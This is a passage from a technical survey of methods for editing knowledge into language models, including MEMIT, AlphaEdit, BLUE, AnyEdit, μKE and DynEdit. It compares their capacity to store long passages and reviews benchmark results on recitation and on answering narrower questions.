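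Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found the same pattern over a wider range of ranks, from 2 to 1,024, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They tested recall of phone books and false facts, in sets of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Higher ranks stored more, but at any fixed rank accuracy fell once the set grew large enough, and it fell sooner at low ranks. In separate tests, adapters in early layers and in MLP blocks generally stored more than those in late layers or in attention alone.

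Back and colleagues also measured efficiency, defined as the largest set an adapter could hold above a fixed accuracy, divided by its number of trained parameters. Efficiency peaked at low ranks and then declined, whereas Tan, Du and Feng had found more bits per parameter at higher ranks. The two measures differ because Tan, Du and Feng counted every stored bit, including partial knowledge of a sequence, while Back and colleagues counted only sets that the model recalled well. A large adapter could therefore store more bits per parameter and still fall short of its potential on Back and colleagues' measure if training used it poorly, as happened in Qwen.

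Splitting a 64,000-token phone book among many small adapters worked better than training one large adapter with the same total number of parameters, but that test assumed the software always picked the right small adapter for each name. When Back and colleagues chose adapters by text similarity to answer questions about research papers, the split system could do worse than the single adapter.

On those questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score from an automatic judge rose from 3.2 to 5.9 when Back and colleagues trained the adapter on questions and answers about a paper instead of on its raw text. An adapter trained to store a text's wording is not necessarily good at answering questions about it, so the two tasks call for different training.

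### One added neuron

At the other extreme, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, edited 10,000 facts with a single extra neuron. The neuron joins the MLP block of a chosen layer and adds

f(a · x) · b

to the block's output. Here x is the vector entering the block, f is the non-linearity, and a and b are the neuron's input and output weights. Like a rank-one edit, the neuron can push along only one direction, b.

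The neuron holds only one of the 10,000 facts at a time, however. Wan and colleagues first optimised a separate set of neuron weights for each fact. They then trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce suitable weights from the text of a question. The diffusion model generates a new neuron for each question, and another network sets the neuron's weights to zero if the question seems unrelated to the edits. Most of the stored information is therefore in the diffusion model.

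When Llama-3 continued from its own output, this system gave the new answer to 98.9% of the original questions and 61.3% of reworded ones. The answers in these main tests were short facts, which ordinary rank-one edits already handle well one at a time, so the results are weak evidence that one neuron can make a model recite a paragraph.

One neuron might still be enough to reproduce the target wording, since a single vector in the middle of GPT-2 could determine a whole sentence. A test of this would have to score the wording, by exact match or at least by ROUGE-L. Semantic similarity would not be enough, because that score can rise while the wording gets no closer to the target, as it did for ROME on UnKEBench.

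## Spreading the edit over several layers

Grimes and colleagues proposed editing more layers when a single-layer edit is not enough. MEMIT is the best-known method for doing this. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* as a way to insert thousands of facts at once, and researchers still treat it as the standard example, for instance in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). But MEMIT edits all of its layers to produce one target vector, so editing more layers does not necessarily let an edit specify a longer text.

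### How MEMIT divides one change

MEMIT changes the down-projections of several neighbouring layers, such as layers 4 to 8. For one fact it works as follows:

1. As in ROME, gradient descent finds a vector that makes the new answer likely, but here the editor adds it to the residual stream as it leaves layer 8, still at the last token of the subject. The original stream plus this vector is the target state, z.
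2. The editor starts at the lowest layer and records the key there. The gap is the difference between z and the current stream after layer 8. The editor changes layer 4 so that it supplies a fifth of this gap.
3. The editor runs the edited model again, measures the gap that remains, and makes layer 5 supply a quarter of it. After further runs, layer 6 supplies a third of what remains, layer 7 a half, and layer 8 all of it.

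If every share arrives in full, each layer supplies the same amount, because a quarter of the remaining four fifths is again one fifth, and so on. But the layers in between may weaken or distort a share on its way up. If only half of each share from layers 4 to 7 reaches the top, the five layers have to supply about 20%, 23%, 26%, 33% and 49% of the original gap. Layer 8 can close what is left because it adds its output exactly where the editor measures the gap.

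At each layer, the change to the matrix is

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

- R has one column for each new fact, containing the share of the gap that this layer should supply.
- K has one column for each new fact, containing its key at this layer. (In the formula for ROME, K stood for the keys already stored.)
- C is the average of kkᵀ that ROME also uses, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ protects existing knowledge better but makes the new facts harder to store. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J.

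ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, so each layer's edit usually falls a little short of its target. For a single fact with key k, the layer supplies a fraction q/(1 + q) of its share, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. If q is 4, it supplies 80%. MEMIT measures the remaining gap again before changing the next layer, so that layer makes up part of the shortfall.

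### One target or one vector per layer

Spreading an edit over several layers does not necessarily let it carry more information about the new text. MEMIT divides the change into smaller steps across five layers, but the new text determines only the target state z. For Llama3-8B, z is a vector of 4,096 numbers at one position, the same size as the value in a ROME edit. MEMIT computes all five weight changes from z and from keys that do not depend on the new text.

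An editor can also optimise a separate vector for each layer. Five layers then provide 20,480 free numbers, even at one position. Later positions can use them because attention in layer 5 reads the edited position before layers 5 to 8 have added their vectors, while attention in layer 9 reads it afterwards. The response can therefore draw on different information at different depths.

Giving each layer its own vector also loosens the norm limit. On GPT-J, MEMIT caps the added vector at three quarters of the norm of the original residual stream, and this cap applies to the combined change from all the edited layers. If each layer has its own vector and cap, two layers whose vectors point the same way can double the total change, though doubling the cap in a single layer would have much the same effect.

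If a text contains more bits than one vector can hold, editing more layers can help only if each layer gets its own vector. A fifty-token passage is far below that limit, so it shouldn't need separate vectors for storage, though it might benefit from the stronger push of editing several layers.

The scores on long targets fit this reasoning. In the UnKEBench tests by Jiang and colleagues, MEMIT's ROUGE-L was only about 7 points higher than ROME's on both models, and far below that of UnKE, which edits a single layer. MEMIT also optimises a different vector and uses a softer update than ROME, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers. But if the edit had lacked capacity and five layers had given it five times as much, the gain should have been much larger.

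Indirect evidence suggests that layers can hold more when each has its own content. *MeMo* (2025) describes a language model built from layers of associative memory and tests it on random text with repeated sequences. In the harder version of the test, the model needed at least three layers to score above 0.88 on 250,000 sequences. But this model divides text among its layers by design, and an ordinary transformer may not be able to use extra layers as effectively.

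### Thousands of facts at once

MEMIT's original results are four years old and concern many short facts rather than one long text. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J. The first two columns of scores give the percentage of prompts for which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The third gives the percentage of prompts about related subjects for which the true answer was still more probable. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the model's text, so repetitive text scores low.

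| Edit | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Related subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| MEMIT, six layers | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME's scores of about 50 are no better than guessing between the two answers. It had worked well for up to 10 facts, but its performance was already declining at 32. MEMIT also scored 97.2 on the original prompts with GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

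Fine-tuning one layer stored the facts slightly better than MEMIT, at least on the original prompts. Meng and colleagues concluded that one layer had "sufficient edit capacity". But fine-tuning also disrupted the rest of the model. Spreading the change over several layers can reduce this disruption. If five layers each add a fifth of a vector, the squared lengths of their contributions total 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5 of the squared length of the whole vector. Smaller additions require smaller changes to the weights, which tend to disturb other outputs less.

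MEMIT differs from ROME in its formula as well as in how many layers it edits, so Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, compared it with a repaired version of ROME on a single layer. When they inserted one fact at a time, the new answer became the model's top choice in 99.8% of cases with ROME and 99.7% with MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and in 99.9% and 97.4% on Llama 2. MEMIT therefore needs only one layer to insert a single short fact.

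They then gave MEMIT larger batches. One layer could take up to 256 facts at once in Llama 2, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, spreading the edit over several layers improved the results for the two GPT models but not for Llama 2. Spreading therefore helps when a matrix has to respond correctly to thousands of different keys, whereas reciting a passage may involve only one cue.

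### Protecting what the model already knows

Later refinements of MEMIT mostly try to reduce its side effects. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each weight change to input directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvalue near zero means that almost none of the keys have a component along that eigenvector. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 as the columns of a matrix U, and computes

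P = UUᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps only its component along the rarely used directions. For a stored key k₀, Pk₀ is close to zero, so a change of the form ΔW·P barely affects the output:

(W + ΔW·P)k₀ ≈ Wk₀

The set of directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero is the null space, which gives the method its name: null-space projection. With P in place, AlphaEdit can drop C from the formula:

ΔW·P = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

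Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in successive batches of 100. Llama3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On GPT-J the results were much closer, at 99.8% and 98.6%. AlphaEdit also preserved Llama3-8B's scores on six general language tests through 3,000 edits, while with MEMIT they fell towards zero. However, AlphaEdit did not fully protect facts about related subjects, whose score on Llama3-8B fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and holds exactly only if the eigenvalues are zero.

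Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main results and then continued to 10,000 edits. Their table gives the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

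At 5,000 edits, all four models did no better than guessing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may run out, but this would not explain why GPT-J later recovered almost completely. They leave open whether that recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that in Gemma-2, an extra step that rescales the MLP block's output distorts the vector the edit is meant to add.

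More worrying for long texts, the edited models wrote incoherently even after 2,000 edits, when their probability scores matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan fixed a fault in the text-generation code, which seemed to solve the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones. They could not determine whether the editing or another software fault was responsible. In either case, a model can prefer the right one-word answer and still be unable to write a usable paragraph.

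Adding facts one after another damages a model more than adding them in one batch, as MEMIT did with its 10,000. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 successive single edits with ROME, MEMIT and a related method, and the models then answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Most methods they tested preserved general abilities for only a few dozen edits. In GPT-J, however, MEMIT forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did, according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

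Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, explain the damage by writing each single-fact edit as a column vector α times a row vector βᵀ. The key k of one fact then also receives an unwanted push from every other edit:

unwanted push = (β₁ · k)α₁ + (β₂ · k)α₂ + …

Each term is small if the edit's row vector has little overlap with the key. AlphaEdit's overlaps were much smaller than MEMIT's, which fits its better results. But they were not zero, so the terms can still add up when the column vectors of different edits point the same way. Success fell sharply once the sum passed a certain size. To slow this accumulation, Cao and colleagues keep new column vectors nearly at right angles to earlier ones.

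AlphaEdit and its successors change how cleanly the weights produce the new vector. They still find that vector by searching at one position, so they have no more capacity for a long passage than MEMIT does.

### Errors from dividing the gap

*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) found that MEMIT became less reliable than ROME on larger models, and attributed this to MEMIT's calculations across several layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the problem in detail in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*.

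They added each layer's share of the vector to that layer alone and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. The lowest layer's share raised it by less than 0.1 in all three models, while the full vector at the top layer raised it by almost 1. A vector optimised separately for any one layer also raised it by almost 1. They concluded that dividing the vector among layers makes edits inaccurate.

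This test is weaker evidence against MEMIT than it seems. In a five-layer edit, the lowest layer receives only a fifth of the vector, and MEMIT relies on all the layers' shares together to produce the answer. A low score for one share therefore doesn't show that their total is wrong.

Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error in the weight change at layer l, when L is the top layer of the range:

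error ≤ (‖R* − R‖ + (L − l)‖R‖) · ‖Q‖

R is the full gap at the top layer, R* is the gap that layer l would have to fill by itself, and Q depends on the keys. The upper limit on the error grows with distance from the top layer, partly because it is looser than it needs to be. The layer receives R/(L − l + 1), which differs from R by (L − l)/(L − l + 1) times R. That fraction is always below 1, so it can replace the factor L − l, which is 4 for the lowest of five layers. Li and colleagues did find that the distance between R* and R grew in their measurements, but they acknowledge that a rising upper limit does not prove that the error itself rises.

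Their alternative, BLUE, provides stronger evidence. It edits only the lowest and highest layers of the range and optimises a separate vector for each. They chose two layers after a trial in which they edited the layers from the bottom up, running a new search at each. On Llama3-8B the searches took an average of 25, 11.1, 0.6, 0 and 0 steps, so for short facts the last three layers needed almost no further optimisation. But 25 steps is also MEMIT's usual limit, so the second search may mostly have continued work that the limit cut short in the first. Some of the benefit of a second layer could then come from the extra steps, which an editor could also run at a single layer.

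With 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's success on Llama3-8B from 65.7% to 99.6%, and its score for related subjects from 51.6 to 83.8. On GPT-J, success rose only from 98.6% to 99.7%. These results show that editing two layers, each with its own vector, can outperform editing five that share one. They don't isolate the effect of dividing the gap, because BLUE changes both the number of edited layers and the way it finds their vectors.

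Li and colleagues also tested BLUE on the long answers in UnKEBench. They combined each method with AnyEdit, which edits a new position for each chunk of text, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L:

| Method, with AnyEdit | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.43 | 80.81 |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 90.33 | 84.68 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.10 | 67.68 |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 84.08 | 77.37 |

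For MEMIT, the second vector didn't change recall on the original questions but improved it on reworded ones. AlphaEdit improved on both. AnyEdit had already divided each answer into short chunks, so one vector per chunk probably had enough capacity, and any benefit from a second would have to come from something other than added capacity. The test therefore doesn't show how well separate vectors in two layers would work for a whole passage edited at one position.

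### The same fact at several depths

An editor can also write the same fact into several layers at full strength. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-J in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They made a separate ROME edit at each of up to six layers, starting from the unedited model each time, then loaded all the edited matrices into one model.

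Spreading the edit over several layers was meant to help the model answer questions that require two facts in sequence, such as which country the tallest building in the world is in. The model has to identify the building before its location, so it needs the first fact at a lower layer than the second. An edit at one layer can't suit a fact that may come first in some questions and second in others. When the edited fact came first, the model answered 28.3% of questions correctly after an edit at layer 5 and 3.3% after one at layer 20. When it came second, accuracy was 3.9% at layer 5 and 10.0% at layer 20.

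Editing all six layers raised average accuracy from 16.1%, the best result for a single layer, to 31.6%. The whole gain came from questions in which the edited fact was second, where accuracy reached 39.8%. Accuracy fell to 23.3% when the edited fact was first. The model often answered with the inserted fact itself, for example naming the building instead of the country.

The side effects were severe:

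| Edited layers | Two-step questions | Related subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.1 | 76.3 | 621 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 462 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 20.4 | 38.8 | 388 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 290 |

He and colleagues attribute the damage to an overly strong signal that overwhelms other information in the stream. Each edit was strong enough to produce the answer by itself, so their combined effect was much stronger than necessary. MEMIT avoids this by dividing one gap among its layers, and BLUE avoids it by optimising its second vector only after writing the first.

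An edit in a higher layer is also less likely to take effect when the prompt is reworded, because the keys from the original and reworded prompts are less similar there. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.80 at layer 5 but only about 0.50 by layer 25. The trade-off may be different for LoRA adapters, which can learn from more than one key. In *LSTMem* (2026), adapters in higher layers of Qwen3.5-2B recalled new facts better but interfered more with old ones.

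The six edits have more free numbers than a MEMIT edit because each has its own optimised vector, but all six repeat the same short answer. Repeating a long passage this way would strengthen the push towards its words without dividing the passage among the layers. To divide it, an editor would have to optimise the vectors together, or one after another, so that each supplies what the others leave out.

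## Editing at several positions in the response

An editor can also divide a passage by position, adding a new vector every few dozen tokens inside the response instead of relying on one vector near the end of the question. Grimes and colleagues suggested using more positions along with more layers, and later work builds on AnyEdit, a method from Jiang and colleagues.

Editing at several positions eases several problems of a single-position edit. If one vector at the end of the question must produce a 120-token passage, the last token is 120 positions away from it. With three vectors spaced 40 tokens apart, no token is more than 40 positions from the vector meant to produce it. The norm limit also applies to each vector separately. In the linear approximation, the push on each token is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens a vector must produce, so each token gets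 about 1.7 times as much push when a vector produces 40 tokens instead of 120. Each vector is also searched for separately.

The extra storage probably matters less. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from sixteen input vectors. That is 448 tokens per vector, more than ten times as many as AnyEdit usually assigns to one.

In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly the loss on a token in Llama-3.1-8B depends on small changes to the internal vectors at earlier positions. The dependence was greatest at the position just before the token and fell steeply with distance, because a change farther back can act only through attention. This suggests that an edited vector can influence a token more easily when it is nearby. However, the plotted result comes from one selected text, and a large, optimised vector may still affect a token that responds only weakly to tiny changes.

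### AnyEdit on a 120-token passage

Suppose the editor wants the model to answer a question with a particular 120-token passage, and cuts it into chunks of 40 tokens.

1. The editor runs the question through the model and searches for a vector to add to the residual stream at the question's last token, so that tokens 1 to 40 become likely.
2. With that vector in place, the editor supplies the question and the correct first chunk. A new search finds a vector to add at token 40, so that tokens 41 to 80 become likely.
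3. The editor supplies the first 80 tokens, keeps both earlier vectors in place, and searches for a vector at token 80 that makes tokens 81 to 120 likely.
4. The editor changes the weights so that the model produces all three altered states by itself.

Each search takes up to 25 steps. The editor can then update the weights with MEMIT's formula, using one column for each edited position instead of one for each fact. The change to each edited matrix then has rank at most three. Alternatively, the editor can train a whole layer by gradient descent, as UnKE does.

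Only the first key comes from the question. The keys at tokens 40 and 80 come from the passage, so the words already recited trigger the next vector, much as earlier words trigger later ones in text that a model memorised during training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a passage extends this approach by writing a key-value pair for every token rather than every fortieth.

### The argument from mutual information

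Jiang and colleagues justify this procedure with mutual information, which measures how many bits one saves in describing one thing by knowing another. Let X be the question, Y₁ to Y₃ the chunks, and h the edited states. The chain rule gives

I(X; Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | h) = I(X; Y₁ | h) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁, h) + I(X; Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂, h)

They then assume that later states do not affect earlier text, and that once a chunk is known, its edited state adds no further information. This lets them replace h in each term with a single state hₖ, and they conclude that the editor should maximise

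I(X, Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁; Yₖ | hₖ)

for each chunk in turn. In practice that means supplying the question and the earlier chunks, and optimising one vector for the next chunk.

The chain rule is exact, and later states cannot affect earlier text in a left-to-right model. The other assumption fails because later positions can attend to earlier edited ones, so the vector that produced the first chunk still directly influences the second and third. The derivation also drops the term I(Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁; Yₖ | hₖ), the information that the earlier chunks give about the next one. That term would be zero only if the chunks were unrelated.

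The search maximises the probability of the passage, which is not quite the same as maximising the mutual information between question and response. A vector that made the model recite the passage after any question would give the passage a probability of 1, a perfect result for the search. But the mutual information would be zero, because the response would not depend on the question.

The method can do without this argument, because the ordinary rule for the probability of a sequence supports it directly:

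log P(Y | X) = log P(Y₁ | X) + log P(Y₂ | X, Y₁) + log P(Y₃ | X, Y₁, Y₂)

If each chunk is nearly certain given the correct earlier chunks, the whole passage is nearly certain, so working chunk by chunk is a valid way to make a passage likely. But the same rule holds for an edit at one position, so experiments are needed to show that editing at new positions helps.

### When an earlier chunk goes wrong

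Every term after the first is conditioned on correct earlier chunks. The editor supplies those chunks during the search, but when the model runs on its own, it must write them itself and may get them wrong.

If every correct token ranks first under teacher forcing with the final weights, greedy decoding makes no mistakes and the assumption holds. Otherwise, the risk of a mistake grows with the number of chunks. If each chunk has a 95% chance of being correct when the earlier ones are, the chance that all chunks are correct is 86% for three chunks and 54% for twelve. The longest target that Jiang and colleagues used has 458 tokens, which makes twelve chunks of up to 40 tokens.

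A mistake in one chunk also weakens the trigger for the next vector. The key at token 40 depends on all the text before it, so if the model rewords the first chunk, the key changes and the edited matrix adds only part of the second vector.

*DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) plots the errors of AnyEdit-edited models by position in the target. As one would expect, the errors build up towards the later tokens, especially in long texts.

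Individual cases are more varied. After an AnyEdit edit, Qwen2.5-7B followed the faulty logarithm solution, on which MEMIT had failed, through to its wrong answer. The wording departed from the target twice near the end but returned each time, perhaps because the equations left little choice about what came next. The same model did worse on a poem about rain. *μKE* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after an AnyEdit edit, it wrote "so spread" in the second line where the target has "widespread". It matched the target again at the opening of the second stanza, then departed from it and ended with an extra stanza. The first error came well inside the first chunk, so a failed transition between chunks cannot explain it.

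### Recall with AnyEdit

Jiang and colleagues added the chunk-by-chunk procedure to three existing methods and tested them on UnKEBench with Llama3-8B-Instruct. The scores are ROUGE-L. The last column covers narrower questions about details in the paragraph.

| Edit | Original question | Reworded question | Narrower questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 30.49 | 28.65 | 22.56 |
| MEMIT with AnyEdit | 92.96 | 85.91 | 41.67 |
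| AlphaEdit | 26.59 | 25.92 | 20.71 |
| AlphaEdit with AnyEdit | 80.92 | 72.22 | 40.56 |
| UnKE | 93.33 | 78.42 | 37.87 |
| UnKE with AnyEdit | 99.68 | 85.75 | 41.45 |

The main results table in *AnyEdit* gives MEMIT's score on reworded questions as 95.60 instead of 85.91. This is probably a copying error, because 95.60 is the semantic score in the detailed results. It would also be odd for a model to recite a passage better when the question is reworded.

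Editing at several positions clearly helps MEMIT, which otherwise fails. The gain is very large, and the comparison is fairly well controlled because the formula for the weights stays the same. The gain is much smaller for UnKE, which could already recite most of a paragraph with an edit at one position. When Su and colleagues reran the tests, they obtained almost the same scores on the original questions, 90.36 for the MEMIT version and 99.62 for the UnKE version. On reworded questions, the scores were 80.51 and 77.48. The UnKE version's 77.48 is slightly below what Jiang and colleagues report for UnKE alone, so it is uncertain whether chunks help with rewording when the editor trains a whole layer.

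The extra searches take little time. Adding AnyEdit increased editing time by about 25% on average. For MEMIT, the increase was just under five seconds.

Jiang and colleagues' longest targets come from EditEverything, a benchmark they built from answers in several fields. They report that AnyEdit, unlike MEMIT and AlphaEdit, remained stable as the target grew. Fu and colleagues found more variation on the same benchmark with Llama3-8B, where AnyEdit's ROUGE-L scores ranged from 69.70 for poetry to 84.38 for code. When they divided UnKEBench targets into four groups by length, scores fell as the targets got longer.

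Recall also got worse when the chunks were too long. Jiang and colleagues recommend chunks of about 40 tokens, because shorter chunks need more searches and longer ones are hard to fit in a single search. Forty tokens is close to the length at which edits at a single position start to fail. AnyEdit therefore keeps each vector's task small enough for one vector to handle under the usual norm limit and number of steps, rather than increasing what one vector can do.

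### Interference between positions

Su and colleagues found, using 20-token chunks, that searching for all the vectors at once with the whole passage as the target worked less well than finding the vectors one after another.

In principle, a simultaneous search should work at least as well as a sequential one, because it could arrive at the same vectors. But those vectors are hard to find, because for three positions in Llama3-8B the search has to adjust 12,288 numbers together, and what each vector has to do changes as the others change. A vector at token 40 that suits the current vector at the end of the question may no longer suit it after the next step. Su and colleagues suspect that the norm limit makes this worse. After each step, the software shortens any vector that exceeds the limit, which disturbs the optimiser's running estimates. The researchers report that removing the limit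 made edits more successful but did more damage to other behaviour.

Finding the vectors in order avoids these moving targets, but the vectors can still interfere when the editor writes them into the weights. Tian and colleagues give a bound for the unwanted push at the position for chunk j:

unwanted push ≤ sum over the other chunks t of ‖δₜ‖ · |kₜᵀAkⱼ|

Here δₜ is the vector for chunk t, kₜ is its key, and A is the inverse of a matrix built from ordinary keys. Interference is therefore small when the vectors are short or the keys overlap little.

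Under MEMIT's formula, if two chunks have keys that each satisfy kᵀC⁻¹k = 4, a layer editing either one alone would supply 80% of its share. When the two are edited together and the overlap k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ is zero, each position gets 80% of its own vector and none of the other's. If the overlap is 3.6, each position gets only 58% of its own vector, plus 30% of the other's. With this overlap, the edit reproduces what the two vectors have in common much better than the difference that distinguishes one chunk from the other.

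Keys from the same passage are likely to overlap because they share a subject and much of their context. Tian and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed 40-token cut with cuts at the tokens to which the unedited model gives the lowest probability. One fixed cut had separated "the product of" from "2 and 3", while the new method cut at the end of the sentence. The new chunks were less alike in meaning (average cosine similarity fell from 0.59 to 0.51), and their keys overlapped less. The new cuts also put each edited position directly before a hard-to-predict token, where the vector has the most influence.

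The improvement was mostly modest, though choosing positions carefully matters a good deal when an editor has only a few vectors. On EditEverything, the average BLEU score rose from 72.64 to 75.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 42.30 to 50.13 for Llama 2. In the same work, the fine-tuning method of Xiong and colleagues, which trains the weights on every token, scored 99.90 with Llama-3.1-8B. Better cuts raised that only to 99.95, because the choice of positions hardly matters when every token contributes to the training.

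### Nested targets

AnyEdit optimises each vector only for the next chunk, although the vector remains in place and later positions can attend to it. Many different vectors might produce the first chunk, and the search does not favour one that also works for the second. The gradient of the whole passage's loss with respect to each vector includes a term for that vector's own chunk and further terms for all the later chunks. Su and colleagues point out that AnyEdit leaves out the terms for later chunks.

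Their alternative, μKE, gives each vector a series of nested targets, like the Matryoshka dolls it is named after. The first vector in the 120-token example has three targets: chunk 1, chunks 1 and 2 together, and the whole passage. The loss for the vector at chunk i, out of N chunks, is

loss = −(1/(N − i + 1)) · [λᵢᵢ log P(Yᵢ) + λᵢ,ᵢ₊₁ log P(Yᵢ, Yᵢ₊₁) + … + λᵢN log P(Yᵢ, …, YN)]

where every probability is conditional on the question and the correct earlier chunks. If all the λ weights are 1, the first vector's loss counts chunk 1 three times, chunk 2 twice and chunk 3 once. The second vector's loss counts chunk 2 twice and chunk 3 once. Early chunks need the extra weight because the search never returns to them, whereas later vectors can still correct the later chunks.

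The actual weights vary. Su and colleagues compare the gradient for the nearest chunk with the gradient for each longer target, and set

λ = 2 − average cosine similarity of the two gradients

A longer target gets a weight close to 1 if it pulls in the same direction as the nearest chunk, since it benefits anyway, and a weight of 2 if it pulls at right angles.

| Edit on UnKEBench | BLEU, original | ROUGE-L, original | BLEU, reworded | ROUGE-L, reworded |
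|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit, Llama3-8B | 77.91 | 90.36 | 66.29 | 80.51 |
| μKE, Llama3-8B | 90.24 | 91.75 | 76.72 | 77.59 |
| AnyEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.86 | 91.68 | 64.94 | 71.47 |
| μKE, Qwen2.5-7B | 96.34 | 97.02 | 75.44 | 75.34 |

With the versions built on MEMIT, Llama's BLEU score on the original questions rose by 12 points but its ROUGE-L score rose by little more than one, so the size of the improvement depends on the measure. On reworded questions, ROUGE-L fell. With whole-layer training, both methods scored above 99 on Llama's original questions, which left almost no room for improvement.

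μKE also used shorter chunks in this comparison, 30 tokens instead of 40 for Llama and 20 instead of 50 for Qwen, so part of its advantage may come from having more vectors. A separate test held the chunk length at 20 tokens and the search at 25 steps for every method. There, nested targets with varying weights were the least sensitive to the length of the passage. They also did better than a loss that gave all the remaining text equal weight.

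Fu and colleagues obtained similar scores on UnKEBench with a different method, DynEdit, which calculates the unedited model's uncertainty at each token of the target. Where uncertainty is high, DynEdit moves forward in smaller steps, so that several overlapping chunks cover the difficult stretch. It also gives uncertain tokens, which tend to be names, nouns and verbs rather than words like "of", more weight in the loss, while keeping a small weight on the rest of the passage. On the mathematical answers in EditEverything, DynEdit raised ROUGE-L for Llama3-8B from 70.73 to 97.76. As with the hard-to-learn tokens in the LoRA experiments, much of the remaining failure seems to come from treating easy and hard tokens the same during optimisation.

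### Using the text in other answers

The scores for narrower questions suggest that models edited with AnyEdit, like those edited with UnKE, recite a passage better than they use it. ROUGE-L is unreliable here, since a correct one-line answer may share few words with the reference. But the keys give a separate reason to expect this weakness. The vector for the third chunk takes effect when the model has just written the first two. A direct question about a fact in that chunk produces different internal vectors, so it may never trigger the edit.

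In one example from *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), AnyEdit, AlphaEdit, fine-tuning and LoRA all failed on two questions about a text the model had just learned. The paper attributes such failures to the model's reliance on the words that came before the fact during editing, and proposes a training method, COIN, to reduce that reliance.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more systematically in *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They call new knowledge composable if the model can pick out single facts from a passage and combine facts from different passages. They edited the model using a general instruction, such as a request to introduce a person, then asked it more specific questions. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's percentage accuracy. The first two columns use UnKEBench, where each passage contains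 five facts. The last two use passages with one new fact each.

| Edit | All facts in a passage | One fact from a passage | Separate new facts | Two or more facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit | 36.3 | 30.6 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| UnKE | 34.0 | 25.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| COIN | 71.0 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 10.7 |
| LoRA | 64.1 | 46.6 | 73.3 | 32.0 |
| LoRA with HPSE | 73.3 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 54.7 |

AnyEdit's score of 36.3 is consistent with its near-perfect recitation elsewhere, because here the test question differs from the instruction used for the edit. The first key may therefore fail to match, in which case the recitation never starts.

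When recitation does start, it can get in the way of answering questions. One passage described a songwriter, Elvin Penner, who had written hits for Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran. When asked which artists he had written for, a Llama model edited with AnyEdit recited the passage from the beginning. COIN's relatively high score for single facts also came largely from repeating whole passages. Another test required combining two edits, one making Christian Science the religion of Louis XV and the other making Ibn Saud the founder of Christian Science. When asked who founded the religion Louis XV practised, the AnyEdit model should have answered Ibn Saud, but it wrote about French Catholicism.

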